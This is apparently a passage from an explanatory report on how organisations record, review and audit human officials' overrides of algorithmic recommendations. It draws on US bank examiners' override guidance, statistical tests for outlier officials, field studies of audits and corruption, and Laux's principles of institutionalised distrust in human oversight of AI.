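Many offices would do better to tie the duty to give reasons to the outcome for the person, rather than to whether the officer agrees with the model. The benefits office could require a reason for every refusal, including those the model recommended. If 40 of the officer's 200 recommendations are to refuse and she clears 10 of them, she has 30 refusals to explain, which takes two and a half hours. Each refused claimant also gets an explanation to challenge. This duty is one-sided too, because it makes paying easier than refusing, but that is justified if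 wrong refusals do more harm than wrong payments. It would also let an officer who took a bribe clear a fraudulent claim without giving a reason, so the office should still ask for a line or two whenever someone clears a flag.

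## Recording overrides and checking them afterwards

A note about a cleared flag is of little use unless someone can later find it, compare it with similar decisions and check that it was true. This is what an office might record when the benefits officer pays the claimant in the hostel (the details are invented):

| Entry | In the hostel case |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and model version | Refuse; score 87 against a cut-off of 80; version 4.2 |
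| What the officer saw | The score and a "shared address" warning, before she phoned |
| Decision | Paid the advance on 3 March |
| Reason code and supporting fact | "Shared address explained"; letter from the hostel on file |
| Who asked for the change | The claimant, by phone |
| Who gained and who lost | The claimant gained; no other applicant lost a place |
| Later outcome | Repaid on schedule |

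The model version matters because offices update their models. If a reviewer reruns the claim in June on a newer version that recommends payment, it will look as if the officer never overrode anything. An officer under pressure can use the entry for who asked to record that her manager phoned about the case, provided the manager cannot edit it. Nobody should be able to overwrite the other entries either. A correction should appear below the original, so that a hospital's "yes" to an organ stays on record even if someone later enters "no".

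The office also needs the same record for recommendations that officers accept. Without these records it cannot calculate an override rate, and it may miss unfair treatment. For example, an officer might clear ten of 20 flagged claims from one hostel and refuse the other ten. Each clearance is an override, and may look sound because a letter supports it. If the ten refused claimants had the same letter and were all foreign, a reviewer would discover this only by reading the refusals.

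Reason codes let a reviewer find every case in which officers accepted the same excuse, but not if many of those cases are filed under "other", as in the organ records. An office still needs an "other" code, because no list of reasons is complete, but someone should read those entries regularly and create new codes for the common explanations. A language model can now sort thousands of free-text explanations quickly, but it cannot recover a fact the officer left out, and a note such as "Spoke to customer, happy to proceed" gives a reviewer nothing to check.

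### How American bank examiners treat overrides

American bank regulators have examined overrides of credit scores for decades, mostly to detect discrimination. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, publishes a handbook for its examiners called *Fair Lending* (2023). It defines a high-side override as refusing an applicant who met the credit score cutoff and the bank's other fixed criteria, and a low-side override as approving an applicant who failed them. The terms also cover prices, so charging a borrower more than the bank's policy indicates is a high-side override.

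The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin to banks, explained how to measure high-side and low-side override rates. If 600 of 1,000 applicants pass the score and the bank refuses 30 of them, its high-side rate is 5%. If it approves 40 of the 400 who failed, its low-side rate is 10%. A combined rate of 7% would not show this difference.

Some banks sent applicants with scores in a middle band, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst and did not count any of the analyst's decisions as overrides. The OCC considered this inappropriate and told banks to measure overrides from the top of the band. Otherwise a bank could reduce its override rate just by widening the band.

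The bulletin also sorted overrides by their basis. Policy overrides follow management's special rules for certain applications. Informational overrides rely on information the score does not include, such as large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides rely on "gut feeling". The OCC expected banks to track how each kind turned out and to phase out those that did not prove effective. A bank can check repayments for low-side overrides but not for high-side ones, because applicants it refused have no loan to repay (the selective labels problem).

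Examiners look for discrimination by comparing individual files. Suppose the cut-off score is 620 and a bank approved a white applicant with 590 because he was a long-standing customer. Examiners then look for long-standing Black customers with 590 or more whom the bank refused. For high-side overrides, they start with a refusal. If the bank refused a Black applicant with 700 because she had recently changed jobs, they look for white applicants with 700 or less who had also recently changed jobs and got the loan.

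If the bank explains the difference by saying that one underwriter is stricter than another, the OCC wants to see that each underwriter was equally strict with all applicants. The bank can't defend opposite decisions on very similar applicants by calling them close calls.

Examiners also check how staff treated applicants before they were scored. They compare 50 refused applicants from a protected group who scored just below the cut-off with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it, looking at whether staff described both groups' finances in the same way and gave them the same help. This could expose loan officers who, like those at the European bank, adjust the entries until an applicant passes, but only if they do it more for one group than another.

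The main limit of this method is that it compares groups by characteristics the law covers, such as race, sex and age. A loan officer who approves loans for his friends may pass every comparison if his friends are a varied group. Tracking repayments would expose him if the friends defaulted, but if they repaid, the bank would need a record of his connection to them to detect the favouritism.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

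OCC examiners used to look for disparate impact too, meaning harm to a protected group from a rule that staff apply evenly. For example, a bank might let staff approve applicants with low scores if they have large deposits. If few Black applicants have large deposits, the rule will mostly help white applicants, and the bank might have had to justify it. In July 2025 OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, according to its *Fair Lending* (2025). A note by the law firm Cooley, *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*, cites a press report that OCC then deferred all its fair lending examinations until the end of January 2026.

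On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change and withdrew the 1997 bulletin. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides. Its most relevant points are that good documentation helps a bank track exceptions and that a bank can use outcomes to test expert judgment built into a model's design. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative or agentic AI. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it.

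Banks still have to account for their overrides because examiners ask about them under anti-discrimination law. *Fair Lending* (August 2025), a manual from the FDIC, the regulator that insures bank deposits, tells examiners to obtain the number of high-side and low-side overrides and any guidance staff received. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) revised its questions in July 2026 and, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law firm's blog, removed disparate impact and some questions about neighbourhoods. But the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Baseline Review Modules* (2026) still has examiners ask how often overrides occur, how staff must justify and document them, who monitors them and what the last check found.

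The withdrawal of the 1997 bulletin therefore matters most for overrides that are unwise rather than discriminatory. A bank can still use the old method to check whether overrides based on its staff's gut feelings lose money, but with less official encouragement than before.

### When one official stands out

A log can show that one official overrides far more often than her colleagues. Suppose they override 5% of recommendations, and she overrides 24 of her 200. At their rate we would expect 10. If each case has an independent 5% chance of an override, the standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies by luck, is:

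√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1

An officer whose true override rate is 5% would be expected to make 10 overrides in 200 cases. An officer who makes 24 is about 4.5 standard deviations above that number. If her true rate were 5%, she would make 24 or more in only about one in 14,000 batches of 200 cases.

Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but there may be an innocent one if her cases differ from her colleagues'. Perhaps her colleagues override 20% of recommendations about people in hostels and 4% of the rest. One in 16 of their cases involves a hostel, so their overall rate is 5%. If she covers the district with most of the hostels, and half of her 200 cases involve one, we would expect 20 overrides from those cases and 4 from the others, which adds up to the 24 she made.

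The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. If a faulty address file produced 14 wrong flags one afternoon while she was on duty, she would have overridden all 14 for the same good reason.

When an agency compares many officials, some will have high override rates by luck. If 300 officers all have a true rate of 5%, about seven will make at least 17 overrides in 200 cases, more than two standard deviations above the average. A reviewer who also compares officers by month, district and type of claim will find many more of these chance results. Twenty-four overrides in 200 cases would still be surprising, since there is only about a 2% chance that any of the 300 would reach that number by luck.

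Offices can also differ from each other for lasting reasons, so a test that allows only for chance can make ordinary differences look alarming. In the made-up example HRSA uses for its reports on organ allocation, an organisation placed 18.2% of 856 organs out of sequence, compared with a median of 15.5%. Chance alone would put an organisation that far above the median (about 2.2 standard deviations) about once in 70 times, yet this one ranks only 21st of 55. If real organisations vary this much, the test will flag many of them, so a reviewer should compare each one with the actual spread among its peers.

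Even a good test will flag mostly honest people if dishonesty is rare. In an agency with 1,000 officers, ten of whom sell overrides, a test might flag eight of those ten along with 30 honest officers who have unusual caseloads. Then 30 of the 38 officers under suspicion would have done nothing wrong. An unusual override rate is therefore a good reason to read an officer's files, but not enough to justify disciplining her.

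The reviewer should start with the supporting facts, such as whether the hostel letters are genuine. Colleagues who don't know what the officer decided can then decide a sample of her cases again, including some in which she accepted the recommendation. The reviewer should also look at who benefited. An officer who makes ten overrides, all for clients of the same adviser, has a normal override rate. The Madagascar researchers found their suspicious inspectors by looking for this kind of concentration. An agency should also check some files at random, because a careful cheat will keep her total close to average.

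### Does checking change what officials do?

Researchers have tested the effect of later checks mostly on public spending and pollution, not on overrides of AI decisions. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before building began that their project was certain to be audited. Olken's team later dug samples from the finished roads and surveyed local prices to estimate what each road should have cost. Making an audit certain reduced the share of spending that went missing by about 8 percentage points, from a little under 30%.

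In the bribe calculation, these audits raised the chance of detection, p, about as far as it can go. Much of the money still went missing, perhaps because officials doubted that auditors would find the theft or that anyone would punish it. The audits also made project officials' relatives more likely to get paid work on the roads, so some officials may have replaced theft with favouritism, which is harder for an auditor to prove.

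Brazil's federal government chose municipalities for audit by public lottery. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. The earlier audit had reduced corruption by about 8%. This is a much smaller effect than in Indonesia, where the 8-point reduction was more than a quarter of the missing money, but the studies measured different effects. The Indonesian officials knew that an audit was coming, whereas the Brazilian officials had already been through one and did not know whether there would be another. Avis, Ferraz and Finan attribute most of the reduction to fear of legal action, which became more common after an audit.

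An audit helps only if the auditor reports what she finds. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

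The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It is still strong evidence against letting a department choose who reviews its overrides, because Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but had reported false readings to please their clients.

Checking can also push people towards whatever the auditors examine least. In Chile, public bodies can buy goods through an auction or, less openly, by contracting directly with a supplier. An auction has more steps, so auditors have more rules to check and more chances to find a breach. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2017; journal version 2024) compared public bodies just above and just below the thresholds of a risk score that Chile's national auditor used, in part, to choose whom to audit. Audits led public bodies to use fewer auctions and more direct contracts.

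Reviewing only overrides, like a duty to give reasons only for overrides, could make accepting the recommendation the easier choice, and some officers might change the data instead of overriding. To avoid this, the reviewing office should also sample accepted recommendations and changes to the data. It should treat a missing form as less serious than a wrong decision.

### Building in distrust

Officials who check other people's decisions can also be incompetent or biased, or have a reason to do the job badly. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing oversight on that assumption. He distinguishes overseers who can change a decision before it takes effect, like the benefits officer, from auditors and others who can only correct it afterwards, but applies the assumption to both.

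Laux borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democratic governments partly because democracy assumes that rulers may abuse their power and limits what they can do. By analogy, the public would have good grounds to trust human oversight if its rules did not depend on the overseers being good. Laux offers six principles, which the benefits office might apply to its reviewers like this:

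- **Justification:** reviewers explain their findings in writing.
- **Periodical mandates:** nobody reviews the same team for years on end.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide serious cases.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** the unit that reviews overrides cannot also change the model's cut-off.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** claimants can go to court, and reviewers answer for their mistakes.
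- **Transparency:** the office publishes what its reviews find.

Nobody has tested the six principles together, but there is evidence on some of them. Auditors reported more truthfully in the Gujarat experiment, which treated them as people who might lie. Tunisian customs officials took part in more tax evasion with traders they knew well, which is a reason to rotate reviewers. The case for collective decisions is weaker, since pairs of officials in the Munich experiment were easier to corrupt than individuals.

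Distrust also has drawbacks. Rotation removes reviewers just when they have learned how a team works, and an honest officer may stop making good overrides if every one leads to an interview. We think the separation of powers is the most valuable of the six, because in Madagascar and at ICE the people who controlled the system could get the result they wanted without a suspicious override.

### Who reviews the reviewers?

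Two reviewers can check each other, which avoids adding endless layers of review. Suppose both read the same files without conferring. One finds eight bad overrides, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first one's eight, which suggests that she catches about half of all bad overrides, so her six imply a total of about 12. Together they found ten, so they probably missed about two. The estimate is too low if some bad overrides are hard for anyone to spot, because both reviewers will miss the same ones.

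Reviewers also need independence and enough authority to get problems fixed. CFPB examiners ask whether a lender's auditors report to a committee of the board and are independent of the staff they audit. The Federal Reserve guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism from experts who have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. If reviewers lack that standing, their reviews can continue for years without consequences, as HRSA concluded about its monthly reviews of organ allocation.

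An organisation may prefer not to look for problems that outsiders could then use against it. American law partly addresses this for lenders. If a bank runs a "self-test" that creates new data, for example by sending in people who pose as applicants, it can usually withhold the results from its regulator. A study of existing loan files, which would normally include a review of the override log, has no such protection. The protection encourages banks to look for discrimination, but it also means that the applicants they discriminated against may never find out.

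### Telling the people who lost out

American lenders must give applicants the reasons for a refusal. A lender can truthfully cite a short employment history without mentioning that the applicant had a passing score and an employee overrode it. The applicant would then have no reason to ask why the lender treated her differently from others who passed.

The OCC and FDIC checklists include questions about whether a bank that discovers discrimination will offer credit to the people it wrongly refused, compensate them and tell them about their legal rights. No law requires a bank to have these policies in advance, but having them may lead examiners to check fewer files.

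It is harder to decide what to tell someone who lost out because an override favoured somebody else. A patient skipped on the organ list or an applicant passed over for a manager's cousin has a strong reason to investigate, but will probably never learn of the override. Notifying them would let them complain, as people harmed by an open refusal already can.

But automatically notifying everyone who was passed over could do harm. If a coordinator skips 200 patients whose hospitals would all have refused a damaged kidney, the letters would frighten people who had lost nothing. An employer that had to write to every applicant who outscored the person it hired might stop recording scores, much as Chilean officials moved away from auctions.

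We think an organisation should tell people when it has used an override to refuse them, and let anyone ask whether an override affected their case. If a review finds that someone probably lost a place because of an improper override, the organisation should tell them without waiting to be asked, and offer a remedy if one is still possible. An outside body with access to the full log could also look for patterns on behalf of people who don't know they were passed over.
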